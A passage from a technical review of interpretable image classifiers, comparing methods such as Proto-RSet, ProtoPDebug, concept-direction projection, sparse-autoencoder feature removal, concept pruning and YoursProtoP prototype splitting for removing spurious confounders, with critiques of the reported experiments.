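The paper's account of the results is inconsistent. According to the text, accuracy fell with every competing method except hard removal, but according to the chart's caption, only zeroing with retraining kept it at a comparable level. The difference matters because retraining with a penalty gave the "removed" prototypes some of their weight back, and more of it as the number of removals grew, which can't happen with hard removal. If the text is right, hard removal, which is an ordinary refit, matches Proto-RSet's accuracy and removes prototypes just as reliably. Proto-RSet would still be much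 faster, and it would still warn the user about removals that would substantially reduce accuracy.

Randomly chosen prototypes are mostly good ones, so this experiment measures how well a model performs after losing some useful evidence. It does not test whether removing a confounder makes the model more reliable.

### Laypeople and coloured squares

Donnelly and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, which Bontempelli and colleagues had also used. They added a coloured square at a random position in every training photograph of 100 bird species, with a slightly different colour for each species, and left the photographs of another 100 species unchanged. They trained many ProtoPNets with different settings and chose the one with the largest gap between training and validation accuracy, because it had probably relied most on the squares.

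The chosen model had 1,509 prototypes, and the researchers found 27 that clearly matched only a square. Participants looked through the prototypes on a web page and removed those that focused entirely on a square. They were paid $15 an hour, plus a $10 bonus if they removed all the faulty prototypes within half an hour. Of the 51 people who finished, the researchers rejected 20, who had either found at most two of the 27 or removed more than two prototypes that came from photographs without a square. The results therefore describe only the 31 people who did the task reasonably well, four of whom earned the bonus.

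The remaining 31 participants removed 80.8 prototypes on average, and the whole session took 33.6 minutes. Donnelly and colleagues call all the removed prototypes confounded, but the average is three times the number they themselves had identified. Some of the extra ones probably covered a square together with part of a bird, and others were mistakes.

The researchers then gave each participant's list of removals to four methods and measured the computing time and the change in validation accuracy. The table shows averages and standard deviations:

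| Method | Computing time in minutes | Change in accuracy in points |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | 0.0 ± 0.0 | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
| Zeroing, then retraining the final layer | 8.4 ± 0.2 | −0.6 ± 0.6 |
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 ± 1.3 | −0.5 ± 0.7 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 ± 52.4 | +0.8 ± 10.4 |

Proto-RSet was about 45 times as fast as ProtoPDebug, even though its time includes an update after each change a participant made. The other methods handled all the removals in a single pass. Proto-RSet's time doesn't include training the original model or computing the initial set, which a developer needs to do only once. Getting an answer within seconds makes it practical to try removing a prototype and see what happens.

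Zeroing alone lowered accuracy by 6.4 points, compared with 0.6 points in Nauta and colleagues' work on skin photographs. A species that loses several prototypes gets lower scores while its competitors' scores stay the same, so the model will tend to predict that species less often. Adjusting the remaining weights recovered most of the lost accuracy. Proto-RSet and zeroing with retraining were almost equally accurate. The study did not test hard removal, which would have been the closest comparison.

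ProtoPDebug's average gain of 0.8 points is too small to mean much, since some of its models were much better than the original and others much worse. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to ProtoPDebug. Donnelly and colleagues retrained it with the original model's settings, which they had chosen because those settings produced a model that relied on the squares.

The validation photographs had no squares, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence of whether the repair worked. A prototype that matches only an orange square has little to match in such a photograph, so removing it should hardly change the prediction. Testing the model on photographs of one species with the coloured square of another, similar to the malignant lesions with pasted patches, would show any benefit, but Donnelly and colleagues didn't report such a test. They did find that removing the squares' prototypes didn't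 improve the model on ordinary photographs. Because the features were frozen, the model could only reweight what it had already learned about birds.

In the same study, one participant's corrections left 21 confounded prototypes with ProtoPDebug and seven with Proto-RSet, counting any prototype whose highlighted box lay mostly on a square. That is a threefold difference, but it looks larger in percentages: the 21 made up 6.3% of the ProtoPDebug model's prototypes, and the seven only 0.5% of the Proto-RSet model's. These percentages imply that the ProtoPDebug model used only about 330 prototypes and the Proto-RSet model about 1,400, so the same number of faulty prototypes would be a much larger share of the ProtoPDebug model.

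Marking those seven would have guaranteed their removal, which is an advantage over a penalty. But even a participant who had found all 27 on the researchers' list missed them, and Proto-RSet does not remove unmarked prototypes. It may even raise their weights to make up for the ones it removed.

### When a removal costs too much

Donnelly and colleagues also tried Proto-RSet on a model that sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven categories. The model had 21 prototypes. The researchers, who were not skin specialists, picked out ten that either didn't focus on the lesion or duplicated another prototype. They removed nine of these, and test accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%.

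The software could not remove the tenth prototype, which seemed to match a confounder, because every final layer in the set relied on it. To check whether the prototype was needed, the researchers deleted it by hand, computed a new set of final layers and repeated the other nine removals. Test accuracy fell to 57.9%.

They present this as a success because the software had warned them about a serious loss. The warning was correct about the test images, but these came from the same collection as the training images. Removing the prototype would lower accuracy in the same way if it matched a strong confounder that both sets share, and the lower score would then be a necessary result of correcting the model. The refusal shows that the model depends heavily on the prototype, but a dermatologist would have to decide whether it should.

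A further experiment showed that the refused prototype had been essential only because the other 20 couldn't replace it. The researchers chose 25 patches at random from the training images and added their embeddings to the model as new prototypes. Nine of these mostly showed background. Removing those nine and all ten original targets left a model with 27 prototypes and exactly the original test accuracy.

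This fits Bontempelli and colleagues' warning about refitting only the final layer. They illustrated it with networks that had two prototypes per species. The bird model in the Prolific study averaged between seven and eight per species, and only 27 of its 1,509 prototypes clearly matched a square, so most species had plenty of prototypes left after a correction. The skin-lesion model averaged only three per category and ran short of prototypes at the tenth removal.

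After a correction, the remaining prototypes need to activate on the images whose classification used to depend on the confounder, and having many prototypes left doesn't guarantee this. The hip X-ray model still had 22 prototypes for fractures after its correction, but for half of the emergency-room images none of them provided any evidence.

Adding random patches as prototypes can fill such gaps without retraining, but every new prototype is still an embedding from the frozen network. If that network learned a lot about orange squares or camera angles but little about beaks or bone, it may give a patch showing a fracture much the same embedding as one showing healthy bone. In that case, no choice of final-layer weights can separate them, so the network itself has to change.

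## Removing marked concepts from models without prototypes

ProtoPDebug and Proto-RSet both start from a list of prototypes that a person can look through, but most image classifiers have no such list. An ordinary network turns a photograph into hundreds or thousands of numbers. A branch in the picture may change many of these numbers, and no single one stands for "branch". To remove the concept from the model, someone first has to find out how the network represents it.

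### Fitting a direction to a confounder

The activations of one layer form a vector, so each image is a point in a space with one dimension per activation. If images with a text label lie, on average, to one side of images without it, the direction from one group to the other represents the label and is called a *concept activation vector*. To fit one, a person only has to say which images in a sample contain the confounder. They don't have to outline it, so the approach also works for confounders that fill the whole image, such as brightness or contrast.

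The usual way to find the direction is to train a linear classifier, often a support vector machine, to tell the two groups apart. The direction is then perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, found that this often gives a poor result. They prefer a simpler formula from earlier work:

$$h=\sum_{x}\,(a(x)-\bar a)\,(t-\bar t)$$

Here *a*(*x*) is the vector of activations for image *x*, *t* is 1 if the image contains the confounder and 0 if it doesn't, and the bars mark averages. The result is always a multiple of the difference between the two groups' average activations.

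A two-dimensional example shows how the methods can disagree. Suppose two photographs without a timestamp have the activations (0, 0) and (2, 2), and a timestamp raises the first number by 1. With timestamps, their activations become (1, 0) and (3, 2). The averages of the two groups differ by (1, 0), which is exactly the effect of the timestamp. A support vector machine instead finds the boundary with the widest gap on either side, which is a diagonal line perpendicular to (1, −1). Subtracting the second number from the first cancels out the differences between the photographs, which makes the groups easy to separate, but a timestamp changes only the first number.

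Dreyer and colleagues measured the problem on images to which they had added a confounder, so they knew how the activations changed. They compared directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The support vector machine's direction in the example scores 0.71. In VGG-16, a widely used convolutional network, the direction from the simpler formula had a similarity of over 0.9 to the average change in activations, while the directions from linear classifiers scored below 0.6. Heatmaps of where each direction responds looked equally sensible for both on these images, so someone checking a direction by eye could easily approve a bad one.

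### Projecting the direction out or penalising it

Anders, Weber and colleagues proposed a repair that needs no retraining in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019). The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner. Their projection replaces the activations *a* of every image with

$$a'=(I-vv^{T})\,a+vv^{T}z$$

where *v* is the fitted direction, scaled to length 1, *I* is the identity matrix, and *z* is the average activation vector of images without the confounder. The first term removes whatever part of *a* lies along *v*. The second puts back the amount that a typical clean image has. All images then have the same value along *v*, so the later layers can't use that direction to tell which ones contained the confounder.

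Dreyer and colleagues retrain the later layers instead, and add a penalty to the training objective:

$$L_{RR}=\big(\nabla_a f(a)\cdot h\big)^2$$

The function *f* computes the model's output from the activations, and multiplying its gradient by *h* shows how the output changes when the confounder increases slightly. The method resembles Ross and colleagues' penalty on input gradients, but it penalizes the gradient along a direction instead of at masked pixels.

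In the timestamp example, let the class score be the sum of the two numbers. The repairs then change the scores as follows:

| Repair | Photograph at (0, 0) | Photograph at (2, 2) | The second photograph with a timestamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Projection along (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Projection along (1, −1) | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Retraining with a penalty along (1, 0) | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Projection along the correct direction removes the timestamp's effect, but it also halves the difference between the two clean photographs, because the first number accounted for some of that difference too. Retraining can make up for this loss. The last row shows the result if retraining changes the weights of the two numbers from 1 and 1 to 0 and 2.

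Neither method works here with the direction (1, −1), because the gradient (1, 1) is perpendicular to it. Projection leaves the timestamp's full effect in place, and the penalty is zero from the start.

Dreyer and colleagues added a confounder to images of one class in each of three datasets. They brightened X-rays of hands, which the network uses to estimate a child's age group. They hid a message in the lowest bits of the pixel values of skin-lesion images, where people can hardly see it, and stamped a time on photographs of tench, a kind of fish. Their fourth dataset, of celebrity photographs, already had a confounder. People with visible collars were rarely blonde, so the networks treated a collar as evidence against blonde hair.

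The table shows VGG-16's accuracy on test images that contain the confounder. Augmentation, a second method from Anders and colleagues' framework, adds the direction to the activations of all training images so that the later layers learn to ignore it.

| Correction | Bright X-rays | Hidden message | Timestamp | Collar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 34.9% | 43.5% | 82.8% |
| Masks with input gradient penalty | 49.8% | 42.8% | 49.6% | 91.2% |
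| Projection | 77.4% | 49.0% | 62.6% | 60.8% |
| Augmentation | 69.0% | 49.5% | 60.9% | 90.4% |
| Penalty along the direction | 77.7% | 57.0% | 62.6% | 92.6% |

Masks made no difference to the bright X-rays, because a mask that covers a whole image can't single out the features to ignore. Projection did almost as well as the penalty on the X-rays and equally well on the timestamps, without changing any weights. But it can greatly reduce accuracy on ordinary test images. VGG-16's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 56.6% on the celebrity photographs, and that of another network, EfficientNet-B0, fell from 84.2% to 19.7% on the skin lesions. Anyone who uses projection therefore has to test the model on clean images afterwards.

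Dreyer and colleagues tried three networks on each dataset, and the penalty had the best accuracy on images with the confounder in all 12 cases, counting one tie. They also write that it doesn't significantly hurt accuracy on clean images. That is a little generous, since EfficientNet-B0 lost 5.5 points on the skin lesions and 4.6 on the celebrities. The repair also wasn't always complete. VGG-16 still classified only 57.0% of the skin lesion images correctly when they contained the hidden message, compared with 74.3% when they didn't.

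The penalty can also apply to only one class. A timestamp shouldn't count as evidence of a tench, but the features that detect timestamps help the network recognise digital clocks. Projection and augmentation lowered accuracy on such related classes, while a penalty restricted to the tench score left that accuracy about the same.

Training VGG-16 with the penalty took about 20% longer than ordinary training, compared with 73% longer for the input gradient penalty. The layers up to the fitted direction have to stay frozen, because further training would change what the direction represents, a problem that Gerstenberger and colleagues' antitypes share. Since the frozen layers still compute the confounder, the later layers can use any of its effects on the activations that the fitted direction misses.

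One remedy is to use several directions together. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) divides a layer's activations into subspaces, each spanned by a group of directions. One subspace responded to Chinese characters that served as a shortcut, and it distinguished images affected by the shortcut from others with an AUC of 0.909. The paper proposes repairing the model by subtracting that subspace's contribution from the class score. But the subspace also carried some legitimate evidence, especially against the class, so the subtraction removes some of that too.

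### Features from sparse autoencoders

Fitting a direction requires someone who already suspects a particular confounder. A *sparse autoencoder* learns a large set of directions without being given any concept labels. It is a small network trained on the activation vectors of another network. It rewrites each vector *x* as a sum of learned directions, called features, and most of the coefficients *f*(*x*) are zero. Training minimises

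$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\,\|f(x)\|_1$$

where *x̂* is the vector rebuilt from the features and the second term, the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, keeps most of them at zero. If a patch's vector is 3 times a water feature plus 1 times a feather feature, setting the water coefficient to 0 leaves only the feather. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains these autoencoders on randomly sampled patches from vision transformers, the networks that have replaced convolutional ones in many systems. It treats each feature as a hypothesis about the model, which an experimenter can test by changing the feature and watching the output.

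In principle, a person could look through the patches that activate each feature and mark the bad ones, as with prototypes, but studies in which people do this are hard to find. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) removes features tied to a confounder from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. It uses labels to separate training images that contain the confounder from those that don't, then picks the features whose average activation is higher in the images with the confounder by at least a threshold τ. It sets those features to zero, one layer at a time. The choice of τ has to balance gains for the worst-performing group against losses for the others. Because the features are selected using labels, as when fitting a direction, the study doesn't test whether people would notice the confounder in a list of features.

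Other work casts doubt on whether marking features would be enough. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the last stage of an aircraft classifier. Blurring the image regions that the features pointed to reduced the evidence for the class more than blurring random regions did. Suppressing the features had a much smaller effect and didn't change the classifier's final predictions, apparently because the evidence was spread over many features. If the evidence for a confounder were spread out in the same way, someone could correctly mark a feature and remove it, and the model could still rely on the confounder.

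A set of marks may also be hard to reuse. Karl Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained two sparse autoencoders on the same layer from different random starting points and matched their features by direction. He then removed a feature from one and its match from the other, and compared the changes in the network's output. The changes were nearly the same for 12% to 70% of the pairs, depending on the network layer and the number of features. When he shuffled the matches, the share was 0%, so the original matches were better than chance. But at the low end, about seven in eight removals would not carry over, and a person would have to repeat the inspection on the new features. Comparing what the matched features contribute to the layer is a better way to predict which removals will carry over than comparing their directions, though it still makes some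 mistakes.

Given these results, the older method still has an advantage when the confounder is known. A direction fitted to labelled images represents the average difference the confounder makes, even if a sparse autoencoder would spread that difference over a dozen features.

### Pruning concepts by name

If a concept has a name, people can judge it without looking at any patches. A *concept bottleneck model* first estimates how strongly an image shows each concept on a list, such as "striped" or "has a long beak", and then predicts the label from these estimates alone. The original design needs concept labels for the whole training set. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) shows how to build such a model from a trained network.

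They fit a direction *c*ᵢ for each concept, using 50 pairs of images with and without it. These images can come from a different dataset. For a new image, the value of concept *i* is

$$\frac{\langle f(x),c_i\rangle}{\|c_i\|^2}$$

where *f*(*x*) is the network's activation vector and the top line is its inner product with the direction. A linear classifier with few nonzero weights turns the concept values into class scores. If there are no example images, CLIP can supply the direction from the concept's name, since it represents text and images in the same space. A public database of common knowledge provides the names, for example that cats have whiskers and claws. CLIP is less reliable for specialised terms, such as the "blue-whitish veil" that dermatologists look for in a skin lesion.

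The list of concepts can leave out something the network needs. On a task with 100 kinds of everyday object, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0% with 170 labelled concepts, and to 60.0% with concepts from CLIP. With only eight concepts, the AUC on one set of skin lesions was 0.947, close to the original 0.963. On a second set it fell from 0.821 to 0.736, although Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe both results as matching the original. They also propose a hybrid model, in which a second linear classifier uses the network's activations directly to correct the errors of the concept-based one. This recovers most of the lost accuracy, but the second classifier may use the confounder in a way nobody can see.

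To *prune* a concept for a class, a person sets its weight to zero. Suppose every training photograph of a table also shows a dog, and the class "table" has weights of 3 for "dog", 2 for "legs" and 1 for "wood". Pruning "dog" halves the total weight from 6 to 3, which can lower the score for "table" relative to other classes. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore rescale the remaining weights to restore the total, here to 4 for "legs" and 2 for "wood".

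They tested this on ten tasks in which a companion object appeared with one class in the training images but not in the test images. Pruning the companion raised average accuracy from 65.6% to 68.6%, and pruning with rescaling raised it to 75.0%. Further training on images like those in the test gave 85.9%. With the hybrid model, pruning and rescaling raised accuracy by 5.8 points instead of 9.3, which is consistent with the concern about leftover information.

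In a further experiment, 30 machine learning researchers and practitioners chose what to prune. They saw the ten concepts with the largest weights for the affected class in each of nine tasks, but no accuracy figures. On average they pruned 3.65 concepts per task and needed 34 seconds. The accuracies below are for the affected class:

| Edit | Concepts only | Hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.2% |
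| Random pruning | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| Pruning by users | 71.9% | 73.6% |
| Pruning whatever helps most on the test images | 74.0% | 76.6% |
| Further training on images like those in the test | 82.4% | 85.6% |

Each of the 30 users improved the model on average across tasks, and eight improved it in every task. Their choices were nearly as good as those of a procedure with access to the test results, and the hybrid model gained almost as much as the other model. The figures cover only the affected class, so they don't show whether the edits made the model worse at recognising the other classes. Even the procedure with access to the test results gained only about three fifths as much as further training did. A network trained on images of tables only with dogs may have learned too little about tables, as happened with the prototype networks that ran out of good prototypes.

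People may also disagree about which concept names look suspicious. Enouen and Galhotra asked users to flag spurious concepts in post-hoc concept bottleneck models and PIP-Nets. Average agreement on the bottleneck models was only 51.4% for Waterbirds and 44.8% for MetaShift, whereas users of PIP-Net generally agreed. An automated substitute for the users flagged more concepts than people did. The evidence that pruning by name is fast is therefore stronger than the evidence that people would prune the same concepts.

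Pruning doesn't show what weights the model would have learned without the concept. *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) estimates them without retraining. It calculates how the parameters would change if the concept counted slightly more or less in training, then extrapolates to the case where it doesn't count at all. It corrects both the part that predicts concepts and the part that predicts labels. But even a perfect estimate would only match a model retrained on the same images, which could shift weight to "leash" if someone deletes "dog" and leaves "leash" on the list.

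### Leaving confounders off the list

In *Constructing Concept-based Models to Mitigate Spurious Correlations with Minimal Human Effort* (2024), Kim, Wang and Qiu try to keep the confounder out from the start. Their method uses a language model and a multimodal model that can answer questions about images. It first collects concepts essential to the classes and filters out those that a spurious correlation could affect. The multimodal model then labels every training image with the remaining concepts, which people used to do. A person can correct the results but doesn't have to.

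For a classifier of waterbirds and landbirds, the list might keep "webbed feet" and "hooked beak" and drop "lake" and "bamboo". The final classifier then has no background weights to prune. People also don't have to judge hundreds of names one by one. Kim, Wang and Qiu report that the approach handles spurious correlations effectively in several real-world tasks.

The labelling is the weak point, because a multimodal model that associates webbed feet with water might report webbed feet when grass hides them, or only because the photograph shows water. The confounder would then enter the classifier labelled as a good concept. *Black Sheep in the Herd* (2025) found that multimodal models give spurious attributes much more weight than other attributes. For example, they treat a computer mouse as evidence of a laptop and a fork as evidence of apple pie. A person who checks a sample of the labels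 should therefore look at unusual images first, such as a waterbird on land.

### Spreading a few labels over the whole dataset

Developers can also change the training images to make the confounder less useful, as CBDebug does. That requires knowing which images contain it, and labelling thousands of them by hand is slow. *SLIM* (Xuan, Deng and colleagues, 2024) has people label a small sample, then extends those labels to the rest.

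The method starts by training an ordinary classifier and drawing a Grad-CAM heatmap for each image. People then look at a sample and judge whether the classifier's attention is in the right place. Because the method arranges the images in a space that represents attention, it can infer labels for images that nobody checked. It uses these labels to select a smaller training set that has a better balance of features and favours images with correct attention. The last step is to retrain the classifier and check its heatmaps again.

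Xuan and colleagues needed human input for fewer than 3% of the images, or under 150 in a collection of 5,000. They report matching or beating leading methods with much less effort. The person's task is also easier than drawing a mask, since they only judge an existing heatmap. But a heatmap shows which part of an image the classifier relies on, not which features of that part it uses. Someone judging heatmaps for Stammer and colleagues' coloured digits would have marked them as correct, although the network was using the colour.

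In *SpurCon* (2026), people label the confounder itself, which avoids this problem and requires even fewer labels. They annotate ten images for each combination of class and confounder, or 40 for a task with two classes and a confounder that is either present or absent. The method uses these examples to build a reference representation for each confounder label, then uses the representations to estimate the confounder labels of all the other images. The AUC of these estimates was 95.4% on Waterbirds, 97.3% on the chest X-rays of CheXpert and 80.9% on a collection of skin lesions. Using more than ten examples per combination made little difference.

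The skin-lesion result means the method ranked an image with the confounder above one without it only about four times out of five. The training that follows may tolerate some of these errors. When the researchers deliberately corrupted labels, most performance measures stayed about the same. Accuracy on the worst group held up better when the errors were in the human labels than in the estimates, perhaps because building the reference from several examples averages out a few mistakes.

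Since SLIM, the human work has shrunk from a few per cent of the images to a few dozen, as long as somebody already knows what the confounder is. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that people may miss patterns they can't perceive, and that manual searches for confounders don't scale to large datasets. *Black Sheep in the Herd* automates the search and reports that models corrected with the attributes it finds perform as well as or better than those corrected with human supervision. It judges the attributes by how well the corrected models perform on new kinds of images, so the comparison doesn't establish that every attribute it found was a confounder.

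## Splitting a prototype that mixes two features

Michalski and colleagues developed YoursProtoP, a method for splitting a prototype that mixes useful features, such as heads and wings, into two. It starts from a trained PIP-Net, and a person decides which patches belong together.

### Finding the mixed prototypes

Nauta and colleagues report that a PIP-Net for 200 bird species uses about 495 prototypes. A person views each prototype through ten patches. Checking nearly 5,000 patches for mixtures would be tedious, so Michalski and colleagues wrote a program that suggests where to look.

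They call a prototype inconsistent if its best-matching patches include two separate groups that show different features, with at least *Q* patches in each group. To find such groups, the program compares the vectors that the network computes for the patches, using cosine similarity. It links two patches if their similarity is above a threshold δ, then looks for *cliques*, meaning groups in which every patch has a link to every other. If the two largest cliques without a patch in common have at least *Q* patches each, the program flags the prototype. It also measures how far apart the two cliques are:

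$$\mathrm{dissim}(C_1,C_2)=1-\max_{i\in C_1,\;j\in C_2}\mathrm{sim}(f_i,f_j)$$

Here *f*ᵢ is the vector of patch *i*. The formula uses the most similar pair of patches across the two cliques, so one very similar pair is enough to make the dissimilarity low.

Everything depends on the threshold. Suppose a prototype has three head patches with a similarity of 0.9 to each other and two wing patches with a similarity of 0.85, and every head has a similarity of 0.4 to every wing:

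| Threshold δ | Linked patches | Result | Dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | All five | One clique, no flag | none |
| 0.80 | Heads with heads, wings with wings | Cliques of three and two, flag | 0.6 |
| 0.95 | None | No clique of two, no flag | none |

The program tries a range of thresholds, adds up the dissimilarities of the prototypes flagged at each one, and keeps the threshold with the highest total. It then ranks the flagged prototypes so that the clearest mixtures come first.

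Michalski and colleagues set *Q* to 2. At that size the dissimilarity between cliques rose sharply, and a higher value would have left fewer candidates. But two patches out of ten is not much evidence of a second feature. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) explain in *Supplementary material for PIP-Net* that rare prototypes may have fewer than ten similar patches in the training images, so less similar patches fill the remaining places. If two of these less similar patches happen to resemble each other, the program could flag a prototype that isn't mixed. Splitting it would train a new prototype on patches the old one hardly matched.

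The program can also miss mixtures because it relies on the network's vectors. If the network gives heads and throats nearly the same vector, their patches form one clique, even if they look different to a person.

Programs can instead check prototypes against marked object parts, if the dataset has them. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) proposes a consistency score based on whether a prototype falls on the same part in different images. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) calls the score's 0.8 cut-off arbitrary and recommends averaging the frequencies instead. It also warns that a prototype can count as consistent while matching the wrong thing, partly because the bird photographs have annotations only for bird parts. A prototype for the branch under a bird's feet might pass as a leg prototype. The clique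 method needs no annotations, so it also works on photographs of cars and pets.

### Copying the prototype

For each prototype they want to split, users see the ten patches and label each one as concept A, concept B or something else. Users decide what A and B mean, and each concept must have at least one patch. The program can also do this step alone by using its two cliques as A and B.

The software then copies the prototype by adding a channel with the same *kernel* (the set of weights that produces a prototype's activations) and the same weights in the final layer.

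The copy does not double the prototype's contribution to the class scores, because the softmax makes all the activations at a patch add up to 1. Suppose the original prototype has an activation of 0.9 on a head patch and all the others together have 0.1, a ratio of 9 to 1. With the copy, the ratio is 9 to 9 to 1, so the original and the copy each have an activation of 9/19, or about 0.47, for a total of about 0.95. If both have a weight of 2 for a species, the contribution to its score rises from 1.80 to 1.89.

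Splitting turns an activation of *p* into *p*/(1 + *p*) for each copy, so the combined activation rises by a larger proportion when *p* is small. For example, an activation of 0.5 becomes two of 0.33, and their sum of 0.67 is a third higher than before. Class scores therefore stay nearly the same where the prototype is clearly present but can rise noticeably where the match was doubtful.

### Training the two copies apart

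The copies now need to learn different features. The software freezes the rest of the network and trains only the two kernels. It uses the patches labelled A, the patches labelled B and a reference set, which it collects automatically from places where other prototypes have high activations. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the activations of the two copies, the loss for a patch is

$$\ell=\begin{cases}-\log p_1 & \text{for a patch of concept A}\\[2pt]-\log p_2 & \text{for a patch of concept B}\\[2pt]\alpha\,[\,d(p_1)+d(p_2)\,] & \text{for a reference patch}\end{cases}$$

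$$d(p)=\max\{0,\;-\log(1-p)-\kappa\}$$

For a patch of concept A, the loss only rewards the first copy for activating. It doesn't need to penalise the second, because the softmax leaves less for the second copy as the first one's share grows. Reference patches need a penalty to stop the copies from spreading to features that belong to other prototypes. Michalski and colleagues set α to 2, which gives this penalty more weight.

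The constant κ, which they set to 0.1, exempts small activations from the penalty. The penalty is zero when −log(1 − *p*) is at most 0.1, so *p* can be as high as 1 − e⁻⁰·¹, or about 0.095. According to Nauta and colleagues, the original PIP-Net does not use activations below 0.1 when it classifies an image, so the exempt activations would be too weak to affect the prediction.

With these settings, the loss for three patches might develop as follows. The activations after training are invented for illustration:

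| Patch | Activation of copy 1 | Activation of copy 2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head (A), before training | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Head (A), after training | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Wing (B), before training | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Wing (B), after training | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Foliage (reference), both copies weak | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Foliage (reference), copy 1 has spread | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.51 |

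Training ends once the copies get 99.9% of the patches right for each concept or the loss stays below 0.02. With about ten labelled patches, this should happen quickly, and the copies could easily memorize the patches instead of learning the feature they show. Michalski and colleagues add random noise to the inputs to make memorization less likely. Since the layers below the kernels stay frozen, the copies can only separate features that the network already represents differently.

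The final layer also has to change. Before the split, a photograph showing both a head and a wing gave the prototype one activation of 0.9, because max-pooling keeps only the highest. After the split, it gives each copy an activation of 0.97. If both copies kept the old weight of 2, the contribution to the score would rise from 1.80 to 3.88.

Michalski and colleagues don't discuss this effect, but they reset the weights of both copies. They draw new weights from a normal distribution based on the layer's other weights, then train only these new weights for one epoch (one pass through the training images). The finished model therefore keeps none of the copied weights, and its accuracy depends on how well a single epoch replaces them. One epoch may be too short to bring the weights for unrelated species back to zero, because Nauta and colleagues found that a PIP-Net needs a few epochs to learn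 a final layer made up mostly of zeros.

### Splitting prototypes of synthetic birds

It is hard to tell whether a split has worked when people disagree about what a patch shows. Michalski and colleagues therefore began with *FunnyBirds*, a dataset by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in which a program draws every bird and records which pixels belong to which part.

A FunnyBird has a neutral body with a beak, eyes, feet, a tail and wings. Hesse and colleagues designed 26 variants of these parts, including nine tails and three pairs of eyes. They randomly chose 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations as the species. The program varies the viewpoint and lighting and scatters objects in the background. It produced 50,000 training images and 500 test images, of which a human expert classified 97.4% correctly.

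Michalski and colleagues score a prototype by counting the different combinations of parts, or patterns, in its ten best-matching patches. *Pattern purity* is 1 divided by that number. A prototype scores 1 if all ten patches show a leg, and 0.5 if some show a leg and the rest show a tail. How often each pattern occurs doesn't affect the score, so nine legs and one tail also score 0.5. In the paper's example, a split produced one prototype for a leg alone and another for a leg together with a red wing. Both score 1 because each shows only one combination, although a person might not see the second as a single feature.

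As Michalski and colleagues split more prototypes, the pattern purity of the split ones rose, mostly during the first few splits. (They write that they started with the prototypes of highest pattern purity, but they presumably mean the lowest, since the highest are the most consistent.) However, the classifier's accuracy fell as the splits accumulated, and they don't explain why. The reset weights could be responsible. The original prototype may also have matched useful patches that weren't among the ten displayed, and the copies may no longer match them.

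This result conflicts with the paper's claim that the method makes concepts consistent without compromising accuracy. Synthetic birds may be unusually hard, since species share all their parts and differ only in the combination. But the decline suggests that splitting reduces accuracy, though the effect could be too small to notice after a few splits in a large model.

The experiment also did not test the clique method. Michalski and colleagues had exact annotations for every part and used them to choose the prototypes directly. They could have used the annotations to measure how many mixed prototypes the program finds and how many it misses.

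### Purity on real birds

Using photographs of 200 bird species, Michalski and colleagues automatically selected and split the ten prototypes with the highest dissimilarity. They measured *purity*, the share of a prototype's ten best-matching patches that show the most common object part among them. Purity rose from 0.84 to 0.90, and test accuracy stayed at 84.3%.

A table in the paper puts the two purity values next to those of other prototype networks, and its caption concludes that YoursProtoP achieves better purity than PIP-Net. The comparison isn't valid, because the values describe different sets of prototypes:

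| Model | Purity | Prototypes included |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 0.44 | All relevant ones |
| PIP-Net with a ResNet-50 base | 0.63 | All relevant ones |
| PIP-Net with a ConvNeXt base | 0.92 | All relevant ones |
| The same kind of PIP-Net, before splitting | 0.84 | Ten selected for inconsistency |
| YoursProtoP, after splitting | 0.90 | The results of splitting those ten |

The first three values come from Nauta and colleagues, who averaged over every prototype a model used. The table in the newer paper repeats the first two but leaves out the 0.92, which Michalski and colleagues cite elsewhere as a reason for choosing ConvNeXt. So the split prototypes came close to the average of an ordinary PIP-Net but didn't exceed it. In a model with 495 prototypes and an average purity of 0.92, replacing ten prototypes at 0.84 with twenty at 0.90 would raise the average by only about 0.001.

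The comparison before and after splitting is more meaningful, though the gain is modest. Surprisingly, even the ten most mixed prototypes had a purity of 0.84, which means that more than eight of their ten patches usually showed the same part. The purity measure may explain this. Nauta and colleagues check whether the centre of a part lies inside the patch, and one patch can contain several centres, such as those of a beak and an eye. The measure also ignores colour, so a prototype that mixes blue throats with yellow ones can have a purity of 1. Purity could therefore miss much of the improvement that a person would see in a successful split.

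The unchanged accuracy suggests only that a small number of splits does no harm, since ten prototypes are about 2% of those in the model. These splits were also all made by the program, on photographs of birds. Michalski and colleagues report no accuracy for cars or pets, or for any model after people had sorted the patches.

### What users thought of the splits

In the user study, 54 people recruited through Prolific judged prototypes on a website. Eighteen worked with birds, 18 with cars and 18 with cats and dogs. Participants in each group saw the ten prototypes that the program ranked as most mixed.

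They first said whether each prototype was inconsistent. If they said yes, they sorted its patches into A, B or something else, and the software split the prototype while they continued with the next one. At the end, they compared the patches of each new prototype with those of the original and chose the more consistent set. The averages were:

| | Birds | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
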